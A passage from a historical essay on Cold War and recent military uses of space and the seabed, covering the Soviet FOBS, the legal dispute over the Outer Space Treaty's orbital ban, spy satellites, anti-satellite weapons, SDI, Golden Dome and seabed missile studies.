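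Such a test would also do far more harm today. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the first burst of radiation from an explosion of 110 kilotons or more at 400 kilometers would endanger up to about 20 percent of the satellites in low orbit. Trapped electrons would then threaten a large share of the rest for months or possibly years, and replacements might have to wait until the radiation faded. Any country that relies on satellites has a strong reason to avoid this, with or without a treaty. That reason is weaker for a government that thinks its enemy relies on them more, which is partly why reports of a Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon have caused such alarm.

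## The Soviet missile that used part of an orbit

The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), which McNamara announced in November 1967, sent a warhead into low orbit and brought it down before it completed one orbit. The Soviet Union was testing it while diplomats finished the Outer Space Treaty, and deployed it two years after the treaty took effect. FOBS is the hardest test of the orbital ban because the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, plainly wanted a weapon very close to what Article IV forbids.

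### A low path around the radars

In the 1960s the United States watched for Soviet missiles with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a few large radars facing north. A radar can't see through the Earth, so the lower a warhead flies, the later it comes into view. For a warhead at height h, the distance along the ground at which a radar can first see it is:

distance = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

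An ICBM climbs to about 1,300 kilometers, according to the Pentagon transcript of McNamara's news conference. Given the Earth's curvature (radius 6,371 kilometers), a radar could see it from up to 3,800 kilometers away. A warhead from the Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) would fly at about 160 kilometers, so a radar could see it from only 1,400 kilometers away, a distance it would cover in about three minutes. Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, an intelligence note for the secretary of state, estimated the warning at about four minutes.

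The warhead could also approach from the south, where no BMEWS radar pointed, so it might go undetected. The middle of the United States is about 10,000 kilometers from Tyuratam, the Soviet launch site in Kazakhstan, over the Arctic and about 30,000 in the other direction. At orbital speed the southern trip takes a little over an hour, about twice as long as an ICBM's flight. McNamara said that FOBS could arrive up to ten minutes sooner than an ICBM if it took the northern route.

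The missile had to reach full orbital speed and carry a braking rocket, so its warhead was smaller and less accurate. McNamara guessed at a yield of one to three megatons, and Hughes at up to five. Hughes expected half the warheads to land within 1.5 to 3 nautical miles of the target, too inaccurate to attack missile silos. *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program* (Gyűrösi 2010) gives a much smaller distance of 1,100 meters. If that figure is right, the weapon was more dangerous to silos than American officials believed.

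American officials expected the Soviets to aim the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) at bomber bases and command centers. American bombers on alert needed about 15 minutes' warning to get away, so an attack with less warning could catch them on the ground. McNamara pointed out that because a city can't move in ten minutes, the Soviets had no such reason to use FOBS against one.

### Three designs and a hurried test program

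According to FAS, Khrushchev boasted in March 1962 of "global rockets" that could come from directions where nobody could install warning equipment. Three Soviet design bureaus were working on such a missile. Vladimir Chelomei's bureau began its version in March 1961, and the government approved Mikhail Yangel's R-36-O in April 1962, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005). Sergei Korolev, who had built the rocket that launched Sputnik, offered the GR-1 (Global Rocket 1).

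Korolev's missile, the GR-1, never flew. The Soviet government ended work on it in 1964 but still paraded it through Red Square, and Western analysts believed it was in service, according to Gyűrösi. Chelomei's rocket lost its chief patron when Khrushchev fell from power that October. Encyclopedia Astronautica reports that an expert commission then found Yangel's R-36 superior. The R-36 was a very large ICBM that NATO called the SS-9, and the R-36-O added a third stage to it.

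Flight tests began on December 16, 1965, with launches that stayed below orbital speed and came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The first two orbital attempts, in the autumn of 1966, failed. Hughes dated the first probable success to January 1967. That launch took place on January 25, two days before the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty. Two more failures followed, then three apparent successes within three weeks that summer.

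Even then, not everyone in Washington thought these were weapons tests. The rockets flew due east from Tyuratam, which gave them extra speed from the Earth's rotation but did not take them toward the United States. According to a staff memorandum of October 17, filed with the Pentagon transcript, the Soviets would need a stronger launcher to attack northward or southward, so they were most likely practicing the return of spacecraft from the Moon. When McNamara spoke seventeen days later, he thought a weapon more likely but had no proof either.

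The first unit went on duty on August 25, 1969. The whole force consisted of 18 missiles in silos near Tyuratam, at a time when the Soviet Union had about a thousand ICBMs.

### The argument over what counts as an orbit

Reporters asked McNamara whether the new weapon broke the treaty. He answered that the Soviets had agreed not to place warheads in "full orbit", and that this was "a fractional orbit, not a full orbit". Sending the weapon around the Earth several times would be a violation, he said, but the Soviets had not done that.

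Article IV doesn't mention full orbits, as Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, pointed out the next day in a memorandum to the White House. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down early. He accepted that an empty test vehicle broke no rule, but thought one with a nuclear warhead would. His physics is hard to fault, and Soviet engineers seem to have agreed, since Missilery.info's *R-36 strategic missile system with 8K69 orbital missile* gives the warhead section's name as the "orbital head unit".

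State Department officials were unhappy too. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, nobody had warned them of the announcement, and they argued internally that the treaty was not limited to full orbits. The Washington Post reported the quarrel on November 5 under the headline "Orbital Bomb Rationalizing Jolts Officials".

The quarrel may have been more about McNamara's reasoning than his conclusion. Spurgeon Keeny, who handled arms control on the White House staff, consulted Raymond Garthoff and the department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, and believed both would agree there had been no violation. Keeny's argument was stronger than McNamara's. He pointed out that the treaty bans objects "carrying nuclear weapons" and that there was no evidence the test vehicles carried any. He also argued that the drafters wanted to stop governments keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a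 "terror or blackmail threat". A FOBS missile, like an ICBM, would leave its silo with a warhead only in a war.

Keeny thought it unwise to put so much emphasis on whether the missile completed an orbit. The Soviet missile could clearly go around more than once, and the US government had not decided what it would say if one did so with no sign of a warhead aboard. He recommended "soft pedalling" the point. Secretary of State Dean Rusk instead told American embassies on November 10 that even a test with a live warhead would be legal, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. He added that the treaty would not stop the United States from building its own FOBS.

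*Bombs in orbit?* attributes this generous interpretation mainly to the administration's need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* considers it more principled. It cites Arthur Goldberg, the American negotiator, who told senators in the spring of 1967 that the clause covered objects placed in orbit, "which means satellites". That was months before McNamara's announcement, so the administration can't have invented the narrow interpretation just to excuse the Soviet tests.

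Critics can still argue that the ban covered only weapons the Soviet Union did not want. The Soviet Union had chosen its missile before negotiators drafted the treaty, and the text it signed did not prohibit that missile, at least as Washington interpreted it. But the wording came from the 1963 resolution, which the two governments had aimed at bombs kept in orbit, and the American papers from November 1967 contain no hint that Soviet negotiators had asked for an exemption. The omission looks more like a gap that both governments found convenient than a deliberate exemption like those in the seabed treaty.

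### Did FOBS make military sense?

The White House staff also disagreed about why the Soviets wanted such a missile. Robert Ginsburgh, an Air Force officer on the staff, developed one explanation in *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (1967). The Soviets might "pin down" American ICBMs by exploding warheads above them, so that the missiles could not safely launch. They would fire a FOBS every two minutes for about 35 minutes, until their own ICBMs arrived to take over, and would keep the American missiles pinned down for ten hours while Soviet bombers flew in to destroy the silos.

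Thirty-five minutes at that rate would take about 18 missiles, the number the Soviet Union later deployed, but nothing else connects the deployment to this plan. Keeny thought the plan absurd. It would require an explosion about every minute, or some 600 over ten hours, and would use up much of the Soviet ICBM force without damaging anything. Meanwhile, the American bombers would be on their way and the Polaris submarines would be free to fire.

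They also argued about the over-the-horizon radars that were supposed to restore the lost warning. These had detected 105 of 109 launches, Keeny wrote. Ginsburgh pointed to trials against one type of Soviet missile at night, in which they had caught only 13 of 18. But an attack on the bomber bases would need many launches. Even at the night-time rate, and if each miss was independent of the others, the chance of missing five launches in a row was:

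(5 ÷ 18)⁵ ≈ 0.002

The radars might have missed a single missile but were unlikely to miss a whole attack. Ginsburgh conceded that an attack out of the blue did not look attractive. He mainly argued that choosing FOBS had not been irrational, because it would have posed a greater danger for longer if the Soviets had worked faster and the Americans had built their radars more slowly. That seems fair, since the Soviets couldn't have known when they started, in 1961 and 1962, how good the radars would be.

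McNamara explained FOBS in much the same way, as a Soviet response to the large American bomber force. The United States had then responded to FOBS with radar. Defenders of the treaties feared this kind of competition in space, and the Outer Space Treaty did nothing to prevent it.

### Why the warheads never stayed up

Defenders of the ban can claim more narrowly that it kept FOBS from growing into a permanent force in orbit. Some Americans saw FOBS and a permanent orbital force as versions of the same weapon. *Two Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* notes that in 1963 CIA director John McCone raised the possibility of as many as 200 nuclear-armed satellites, with FOBS as the variant kept on the ground. In January 1968 The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Weapons and Outer Space* called it "simplicity itself" to convert the Soviet missile for several orbits. Yet *The Province of All Mankind*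 records that the Soviet Union never put a warhead in orbit.

The tests don't show that the treaty restrained the Soviets. The test flights ended at Kapustin Yar, which lies west of Tyuratam, so a payload launched eastward from Tyuratam would have come down just short of a full orbit even without a treaty. The Soviets had also chosen a silo-based missile before any ban existed. Leaving the warhead in orbit would have sacrificed surprise, which was the weapon's whole purpose.

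*FOBS, MOBS* says that the Soviet Union explored a multiple-orbit version, but describes it only as a concept. Under McNamara's interpretation of the treaty, a second orbit would have brought a public accusation of cheating against Moscow. That prospect may have discouraged some Soviet officials, but there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union planned to go beyond the concept.

### SALT II and the end of the Soviet force

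The most common explanation for the end of FOBS is better American warning. Infrared satellites began watching for launches in the early 1970s, and new radars in Massachusetts and California later covered the approaches that BMEWS did not. Gyűrösi concludes that without surprise, FOBS was just an expensive missile with one warhead, while later versions of the R-36 carried several. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that improved submarine missiles gave Moscow a stealthier way to strike first.

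All this explains why the force stayed small and why the Soviets could part with it, but not why they deployed it. McNamara had described the new radar publicly in 1964, by his own recollection, and expected it to be fully operational by February 1968, a year and a half before the first FOBS unit went on duty. The Soviet Union therefore deployed the weapon after its main advantage had largely gone. American experts told the Washington Post at the time that a Soviet weapon didn't need to pass the Pentagon's cost-effectiveness tests (Wilson 1967, *Calls for U.S. Counter-Weapon Intensify*). Downs and colleagues state that neither superpower had cost-effective plans for major weapons in these places. That may be true of FOBS, but the Soviet Union still deployed it.

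The two governments banned FOBS by name in SALT II, the strategic weapons treaty they signed in June 1979. It prohibited deploying such missiles and also developing and testing them, which the Outer Space Treaty had not restricted. It also required the Soviet Union to destroy 12 of the 18 silos and convert the other six. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, and it never entered into force.

The Soviets complied anyway. They began dismantling the installations in 1982, took the last missiles off duty in early 1983 and started removing them from the silos in May 1984. Missilery.info gives SALT II as the reason. *FOBS, MOBS* argues that the weapon was obsolete and that Moscow had probably kept it so long as a bargaining chip. These explanations are compatible, because Moscow would lose little by trading away an obsolete weapon. SALT II probably affected when and how the force ended, which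 is modest restraint, but more than the Outer Space Treaty achieved in this case.

### China's test and the return of interest

The START treaty of 1991 banned fractional orbital missiles again, and this time the ban was legally binding. It was in force from 1994 until the treaty expired in 2009. The successor treaty, New START, left the ban out.

On July 27, 2021, China launched a missile that flew around the world and then released a hypersonic glide vehicle, a maneuvering craft that could carry a nuclear warhead. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. The US Defense Department later said the whole flight covered about 40,000 kilometers and lasted more than 100 minutes. That distance is roughly the Earth's circumference, so under McNamara's rule the legality of an armed flight could depend on exactly where the vehicle came down. Keeny's first question, whether the test vehicle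 carried a nuclear weapon, is much easier to apply.

*Two Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* argues that the orbital path matters less than the possibility that the glide vehicle can release smaller weapons. Russia has also shown interest, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a video of the new Sarmat missile sending a warhead the long way around the globe. The State Department did not accuse Russia of breaking Article IV. Such systems now appeal partly because they could get past missile defenses, the subject of a chapter in FPRI's *Russian Thinking About Anti-Satellite Warfare* (2026).

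In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have 60 of these missiles by 2035 and Russia 12. That Chinese force would be more than three times as large as the Soviet one. If either country deploys them, the United States will find it hard to object under the Outer Space Treaty, because US officials decided in 1967 that such a missile was legal.

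## Military uses of space that the Outer Space Treaty allowed

Besides FOBS, Article IV still allowed spy satellites, armed space stations, lasers and interceptors in orbit after 1967, and the superpowers worked on all of them. Its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit would have been worth little if it only moved the competition into equally dangerous projects, but it may also have helped to protect the satellites that each side used to watch the other. That would count in its favor even if neither side had wanted a bomb in orbit.

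### How spy satellites became acceptable

In 1962 Soviet diplomats were still trying to outlaw spy satellites. According to the CIA, they raised the issue at the United Nations in a draft declaration of principles. That September, *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, a press report in Papers Past, described a nine-point Soviet plan that would have banned spacecraft with "espionage" cameras. The United States had rejected all nine points.

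*Surveillance from Space* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, October 1963) describes the legal dispute. American lawyers argued that watching a closed society for signs of war was lawful as self-defense. The Soviets replied that they would never start a war, so a system for detecting their preparations for one could only be meant for attacking them.

The United States kept saying that space was for peaceful purposes, but if "peaceful" meant "civilian", its spy satellites were illegitimate. The policy that the National Security Council (1962) recorded on July 10 dealt with this partly by changing the vocabulary. Officials would speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites, and would look into occasionally calling weather satellites "photographic" too, so that the public got used to the idea. They would reject any definition of peaceful use that did not "embrace unlimited observation". The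 policy supported banning weapons of mass destruction from orbit but ruled out any ban on reconnaissance.

Kennedy turned this into a public argument with National Security Action Memorandum 183 (NSAM 183). According to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *NSAM 183, Space Program of the United States* (1962), his adviser McGeorge Bundy sent it on August 27 to the heads of the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, NASA and other agencies. They were to defend the American space program at the United Nations by distinguishing military uses of space from aggressive ones, which people tended to confuse. A camera over a missile base served the armed forces but attacked nobody, while a nuclear bomb in the same orbit would threaten everyone beneath it. Nine days later Gilpatric publicly renounced such bombs, which made the argument easier to believe.

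The distinction also suited the Air Force. That August, its secretary, Eugene Zuckert, complained to Kennedy that constant talk of peaceful uses made military programs look "war-like and aggressive", according to Shafran Collectibles' *John F. Kennedy 1962 Typed Memorandum With Handwritten Edits*, a dealer's description of the papers. The American reading also had support among lawyers. In *The International Law of Outer Space*, a study for the Naval War College, Christol took "peaceful" to mean "nonaggressive and beneficial".

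Moscow's position softened in the summer of 1963. On July 8 Khrushchev met Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, and seemed to think a partial test ban was possible, according to the CIA's *Spaak's 8 July Conversation with Khrushchev*. He also told Spaak that Soviet satellites were photographing the United States, and offered to show him some of the pictures. Later that month Cleveland and Meeker (1963) told Secretary of State Rusk in *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions* that the test ban talks and Moscow's split with China had improved the chances of agreement on space law. In December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space that did not mention reconnaissance.

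Moscow had relaxed its demand for a ban on spy satellites without giving it up. Some accounts treat this as part of a bargain in which Washington condemned aggressive satellites and won acceptance for military ones. The timing fits, since Gromyko offered to ban bombs in orbit that September. American officials gave a different explanation in the CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964), a memo to senior members of the administration. They thought the Soviets had begun taking their own pictures and were willing to live with American satellites "for the moment", partly because Moscow had no feasible way to stop them.

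The promise not to put nuclear weapons in orbit probably made American satellites more respectable, but it was probably not why the Soviet Union tolerated them. The ban's lack of inspections may have mattered more, since inspections would have exposed the satellites themselves.

### Watching, warning and navigating

By about 1969 American satellites were photographing 145 million square miles of Soviet and Chinese territory a year, according to the NRO's *The National Reconnaissance Program*. This was roughly twelve times the area of the two countries. The broad-coverage cameras could make out features seven to ten feet across, and the best cameras could make out features of one to three feet. Even the earlier Corona satellites had let the United States count Soviet ballistic missiles exactly, according to McDonald and Widlake's *Looking Closer and Looking Broader*.

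During the 1960s the United States tested infrared satellites that could detect a missile soon after it left the ground, and in November 1970 it launched the first satellite of an operational series, the Defense Support Program. The Navy's Transit navigation satellites began helping missile submarines fix their positions in 1964, and the first satellite of Transit's successor, GPS, was launched in 1978. Not all of these unarmed satellites made war less likely. A warning satellite makes a surprise attack less tempting, but a navigation satellite can make a missile or bomb more accurate.

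Reconnaissance satellites also made other treaties possible. American arms control officials were convinced that the Soviet Union would never accept inspectors on its soil, so in 1968 they proposed to rely as far as necessary on "national means of verification", which the NRO explained meant satellite reconnaissance for the United States. The Space Review finds surprisingly little early American doubt that satellites could verify compliance, and signs by the early 1970s that some people overestimated them. In the 1972 agreements on missile defenses and offensive missiles, each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification. The Outer Space Treaty had protected spy satellites only indirectly, through its general rules on free use and harmful interference.

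American governments have kept Kennedy's distinction. The White House's *NSDD 42 Reagan National Space Policy Fact Sheet*, as revised in June 1987, describes satellite photography as peaceful even when it is used to collect intelligence. By fiscal year 1984, the Pentagon's space budget had overtaken NASA's, at about $10.6 billion to $7.2 billion. In 1963, NASA's budget had been more than twice the Pentagon's space budget.

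### Soldiers in orbit

The Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) was an American plan for a series of small military space stations. Crews of two would launch in a modified Gemini capsule and work in orbit for 30 days. President Johnson announced the program in August 1965, and the Air Force chose 17 pilots and built prototype hardware, according to NASA. Much of the program's work was secret. In a June 1969 letter released by the NRO, the deputy secretary of defense reminded the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that MOL's main purpose had always been very detailed photography.

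The treaty did not block the US Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL), since the station carried no weapon of mass destruction. Soviet protests did not block it either. In *Soviet Criticism of the US MOL Program*, Hughes (1965) expected Moscow to keep complaining but to stay within limits it had set for itself. Soviet engineers were by then designing their own military station.

An automatic camera turned out to be the more serious rival. The government had spent about $1.3 billion on MOL by the spring of 1969, and the program had slipped by two and a half years. An NRO paper compared the cost of finishing it with that of flying the same kind of camera without a crew. Using the middle of the paper's ranges, the cost in millions of dollars of completing development and making ten launches would have been:

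with a crew: 1,295 + 10 × 135 = 2,645

without a crew: 945 + 10 × 70 = 1,645

The government canceled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) on June 10, 1969, less than two years after the treaty took effect. The Department of the Air Force (1969) told Congress that cheaper unmanned spacecraft could carry out most essential military missions in space. The program therefore ended because it was redundant and expensive.

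The Soviet counterpart, Almaz, did fly. Vladimir Chelomei's bureau designed it for reconnaissance and gave it an aircraft cannon to fend off American spacecraft. The crew could aim the cannon only by turning the whole station. Three Almaz stations reached orbit between 1973 and 1976 under the civilian name Salyut, although the first failed before a crew could board. In January 1975, after Salyut 3's crew had left, ground controllers fired its cannon. Barentine and Venkatesan call the cannon the only space-to-space weapon known to have been deployed in orbit.

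A cannon is a conventional weapon, so Article IV permitted it. The Soviet Union gave up crewed Almaz flights in 1978 because automatic satellites could take the pictures, which was much the same reason the United States had dropped MOL. The Soviet Union also had a civilian line of stations by then.

### Non-nuclear weapons against satellites

The United States was interested in attacking satellites without nuclear explosions before the treaty existed. In 1960 the Air Force won approval for SAINT, a satellite that would approach within 50 feet of another to inspect it, and that might later destroy it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* reports that the Air Force had planned to spend $56 million on the first flights and had spent over $100 million by December 1962, when it canceled them. It adds that NASA's Gemini flights were going to demonstrate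 a rendezvous in orbit anyway, and that the command that would have operated SAINT warned that an enemy could bankrupt the program with cheap decoys. The Pentagon dropped the rest of the program in 1965.

Some officials opposed anti-satellite weapons in principle. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, argued that satellites were far more important to the United States than to the Soviet Union, which could learn most of what it needed from American magazines. The July 1962 policy reflected the same concern. Under it, any actual anti-satellite test required White House approval, and officials were to promote the idea that attacking another country's spacecraft in peacetime was illegal. The policy imposed some restraint five years before the treaty, but it did so because of the satellites' value.

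The Soviet Union was less cautious and tested a co-orbital anti-satellite weapon about 20 times between 1968 and 1982, with a pause from 1971 to 1976 that may have been meant to help the missile talks. The weapon entered orbit, caught up with its target within one or two orbits and exploded nearby, scattering fragments. It could legally enter orbit because it used conventional explosives.

After the tests resumed, President Gerald Ford ordered a new American ASAT two days before he left office in January 1977. Jimmy Carter continued the work and also opened talks on limiting ASATs, but the talks ended in 1979 without an agreement. On September 13, 1985, an F-15 fighter launched a missile that climbed to about 555 kilometers and destroyed an old American research satellite by hitting it.

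The F-15 weapon worked but never entered service. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, as long as other states also held back. Congress responded in December 1985 by barring further American tests against objects in space while the Soviet moratorium lasted. This ban and a roughly tenfold rise in the estimated cost led the Air Force to give up the program in 1988. The Outer Space Treaty did not prohibit the weapon, but the Soviet declaration apparently helped to stop it.

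### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams and small interceptors, many of which would have been stationed in orbit. The Soviet Union objected at once, and that autumn it proposed a treaty at the United Nations to ban the use of force in space and from space against the Earth. It was also developing its own orbital laser. A large test vehicle for the laser, Polyus, failed to reach orbit in May 1987.

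Article IV affected one American design, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which some physicists at the Livermore laboratory wanted to build. Keeping such a device in orbit would have broken the treaty, so its supporters discussed launching it from submarines once an attack had begun. They also had a military reason to prefer this, because a laser waiting in orbit would have been an easy target.

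The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a stronger legal obstacle to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) than the Outer Space Treaty, because it prohibited developing, testing or deploying missile defenses based in space. Reagan's officials claimed in 1985 that it allowed them to develop and test new technologies such as lasers. Congress disagreed, and from 1987 it refused to fund tests that would violate the earlier, stricter interpretation. The ABM Treaty therefore slowed SDI through the limits Congress placed on its funding.

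The Clinton administration closed SDI in May 1993, after the government had spent around $30 billion. No interceptor or laser was in orbit. The program ended mostly because it was expensive and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The Pentagon also wanted the money for defenses against shorter-range missiles.

### Did the ban divert the competition?

A ban on a weapon can divert money only if a government would otherwise have spent it on that weapon. The United States had spent almost nothing on orbital bombs beyond studies, and the Soviet Union spent its money on FOBS, which it chose before any ban existed. Spy satellites, SAINT and the Army's first anti-satellite missile all predate the 1963 resolution. The American draft of the treaty covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies. According to *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a chapter of Buono's history, the American delegates readily accepted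 the Soviet wish to cover all of space because this did not interfere with American plans.

Weapons stayed on the ground more for engineering reasons than legal ones. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, said in October 1963 that a given rocket could attack satellites more accurately and with a larger payload from the ground than from orbit. In another chapter, *Lunartics!*, Buono gives politics and ethics equal weight, but for the programs described here, cost and redundancy are much easier to find in the documents.

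The argument that the ban protected satellites is stronger. In the 1960s the usual public argument for American ASATs was that an unidentified Soviet satellite might contain a nuclear bomb. If both governments had put bombs in orbit, each would have had an urgent reason to inspect the other's satellites and prepare to destroy them, and could easily have mistaken a spy satellite for a bomb. A US government statement for fiscal year 1980, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, says that the nuclear ASAT on Johnston Island closed because the Soviets had never deployed the threat it was meant to counter, and that the Outer Space Treaty prohibited that threat.

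The statement dates from several years after the closure, when Carter's officials were trying to negotiate limits on ASATs and had reason to speak well of treaties. Chun's reasons, such as corrosion and a shortage of rockets, still seem more immediate. The Federation's history concludes that nobody knows how far the agreements of 1963 and 1967 affected American ASAT programs. The ban most likely left most of the competition unchanged and made satellites somewhat safer by removing the best excuse for attacking them, though their usefulness to both sides protected them more.

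### Golden Dome and the limits on anti-satellite tests

The United States again plans to put missile interceptors in orbit. President Trump ordered work on a national missile defense in January 2025, and in May he said the plan, by then called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion. Golden Dome includes space-based interceptors that would hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight. The Space Force began awarding contracts for prototype interceptors in late 2025.

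These interceptors have the same problem as orbital bombs, because most of them are in the wrong place at any moment. Suppose an interceptor 500 kilometers up has 150 seconds to reach a rising missile and averages 5 kilometers a second. It can cover a circle with a radius of 750 kilometers, or about 1.77 million square kilometers. The whole sphere at that height has an area of about 593 million, so the number needed to keep one interceptor within reach, on average, is:

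593 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 335

Orbits that favor the right latitudes would reduce this, perhaps by half, but ten missiles launched together from one area would multiply it by ten. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that a system able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. The past failures suggest that cost is a greater threat to this plan than the law is, but they don't prove that it will fail, because rockets have become much cheaper since SDI.

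Article IV does not forbid such interceptors as long as they carry no nuclear warhead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade them until the United States left it in 2002. That year two former US government lawyers, George Bunn and John Rhinelander, argued in *Outer Space Treaty May Ban Strike Weapons*, published in Arms Control Today, that the Outer Space Treaty could be used against them. It requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries and lets them ask for consultations about harmful activities. A large majority of the parties, they argued, could decide that these rules prohibit weapons in orbit that are designed to strike satellites or missiles.

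Bunn was general counsel of the American arms control agency during the negotiations, so his view deserves some weight. But he and Rhinelander called this only a permissible interpretation, and this reading would make the specific ban on weapons of mass destruction largely unnecessary. The Soviet ASAT and the Almaz cannon also count against it, and the parties have not agreed on it since. The United States would almost certainly reject it.

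Governments have made a little more progress in limiting tests that destroy satellites. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and left more than 3,000 trackable pieces in orbit. The United States carried out a similar test in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests with missiles launched from the Earth, and more than 30 other governments have since made the same promise. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it too. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

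The resolution is not binding, and its critics accused the United States of obstructing broader limits on weapons in space. Their criticism of its scope has some merit. A country that keeps the promise may still build an anti-satellite missile and test it by flying it past a target, as the Air Force did with Program 437. The promise also does not cover interceptors fired from orbit, and an interceptor that can hit a rising missile could probably hit a satellite too.

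## Plans to base missiles on the ocean floor

The ocean floor appealed to planners because missiles there, like missiles on the Moon, might survive a surprise attack, and it was far easier to reach than the Moon. But there is no good evidence that any government built a seabed missile before the 1971 treaty, and little evidence that anyone designed one in detail.

### The studies of the 1960s

New materials were making missile bases on the ocean floor less far-fetched. Barry (1972), in *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*, noted that titanium, glass-reinforced plastic and strong steels could lead to submarine hulls that worked at 20,000 feet, deep enough to reach nearly all of the ocean floor. He listed military uses only as a possibility, after mining and research.

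In a project called Hydra, the US Navy had tested the last step of a seabed launch by repeatedly firing research rockets that floated upright in the water without a launcher. A missile could have floated up from the bottom and ignited in the same way. But Hydra's rockets started at the surface, and there seems to be no public record of an American test in which a missile sat on the bottom before launch.

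The Pentagon considered seabed bases, at least briefly, in STRAT-X, the Institute for Defense Analyses' 1966–67 study of future missile forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon encouraged the researchers in a January 1967 memo to ignore "potential management problems or political influences". They could consider missiles based on land, on water, underwater or in aircraft, but not manned bombers or orbital bombardment. FAS lists seabed platforms, "perhaps located in Hudson Bay", among alternatives it says ranged from the sublime to the ridiculous. The panel concluded that a new long-range missile submarine, which later became Trident, would cost the least.

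The institute's study is the best evidence of how much the United States wanted seabed missiles before the treaty. The panel preferred a submarine, even though it had permission to ignore politics and no ban yet existed. Malta first asked the United Nations to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes in August 1967, the same month the institute submitted its study. Downs and colleagues' remark that neither superpower had cost-effective plans for major weapons in these places is therefore much better supported for the seabed than for FOBS. The treaty might not have prohibited the Hudson Bay idea, because Canada regards the bay as its own internal waters and could have agreed to host the missiles.

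There is even less evidence of Soviet plans. American intelligence agencies wrote a special estimate in 1968 on weapons of mass destruction on the seabed, but no Soviet design for a seabed missile from those years seems to have come to light.

### What the United States already had on the seabed

The American armed forces did want to use the ocean floor, but mainly for listening. From the 1950s the Navy laid lines of underwater microphones there, connected by cable to stations on shore. A submarine's noise usually reaches one end of a line before the other, and the delay can be used to work out the submarine's direction. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 meters a second, so if it reaches one end of a 300-meter line a tenth of a second early, the submarine is 150 meters closer to that end. Its direction is then about 30 degrees from perpendicular to the line. A bearing from another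 line shows roughly where the submarine is.

In 1968, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet representative on a UN committee called for a ban on all military use of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the Soviet draft treaty of March 1969 would have imposed one beyond twelve miles offshore. TIME reported that autumn that such a ban would have required the United States to disconnect the devices it used to track Soviet submarines. American diplomats publicly objected that nobody could verify so broad a ban. This was a fair objection, but not their only reason for rejecting the proposal.

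In a memorandum of April 22, 1969, attached to a briefing paper by Ware (1969) in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country. They believed the Soviets had "little or nothing" there to inspect. Moscow was therefore offering to give up almost nothing in return for Washington dismantling a system it relied on.

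This also explains why the Pentagon turned against inspection. In 1968 American diplomats had insisted that any limit on military use of the seabed include effective verification. A year later the Chiefs wanted no inspection article at all, and Ware acknowledged that this reversed the department's long-held view on every arms control agreement. The Chiefs argued that the hard part was finding a hidden weapon, and that a right to inspect it afterwards would add little. They also feared that other governments would use such a right to press the United States to reveal where its underwater devices were and what they did.

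The Chiefs opposed even a ban limited to nuclear weapons, though they conceded that it threatened programs the United States might want in the future rather than "current programs". They wrote that it was too early to decide whether the country would need missiles on the seabed, but that "such a requirement is a possibility". They had some reason to think so, because the Soviet Union had more land on which to spread out its missiles and poorer access to the deep oceans. A ban would therefore restrict the United States more.

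The Joint Chiefs' staff expected to lose the argument, according to *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written by two members of the National Security Council staff. The Chiefs therefore prepared to argue that the ban should cover only fixed weapons, start three miles from shore instead of twelve, leave out the strip along other countries' coasts, and include no inspection. Keeny and Halperin thought none of these points was of overriding importance. They predicted that Washington would eventually agree to ban vehicles that crawl along the bottom if the Soviets dropped their proposed ban on other military activities.

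The final treaty was close to that prediction. It covered crawlers but not listening devices, so the United States could keep the equipment it was using while giving up weapons it did not have. The Chiefs' objections show that they valued the option of seabed missiles, though not enough to produce a program, and the White House staff did not expect the Chiefs to prevail.

The Chiefs privately called the country's means of verification inadequate, and they were probably right. American diplomats argued in public that any installation for nuclear weapons would be large, elaborate and hard to build in secret, according to FAS. A silo dug into the seabed would fit that description, but a missile in a capsule, the design the Pentagon later considered, would need much less construction.

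### ORCA and the submarine

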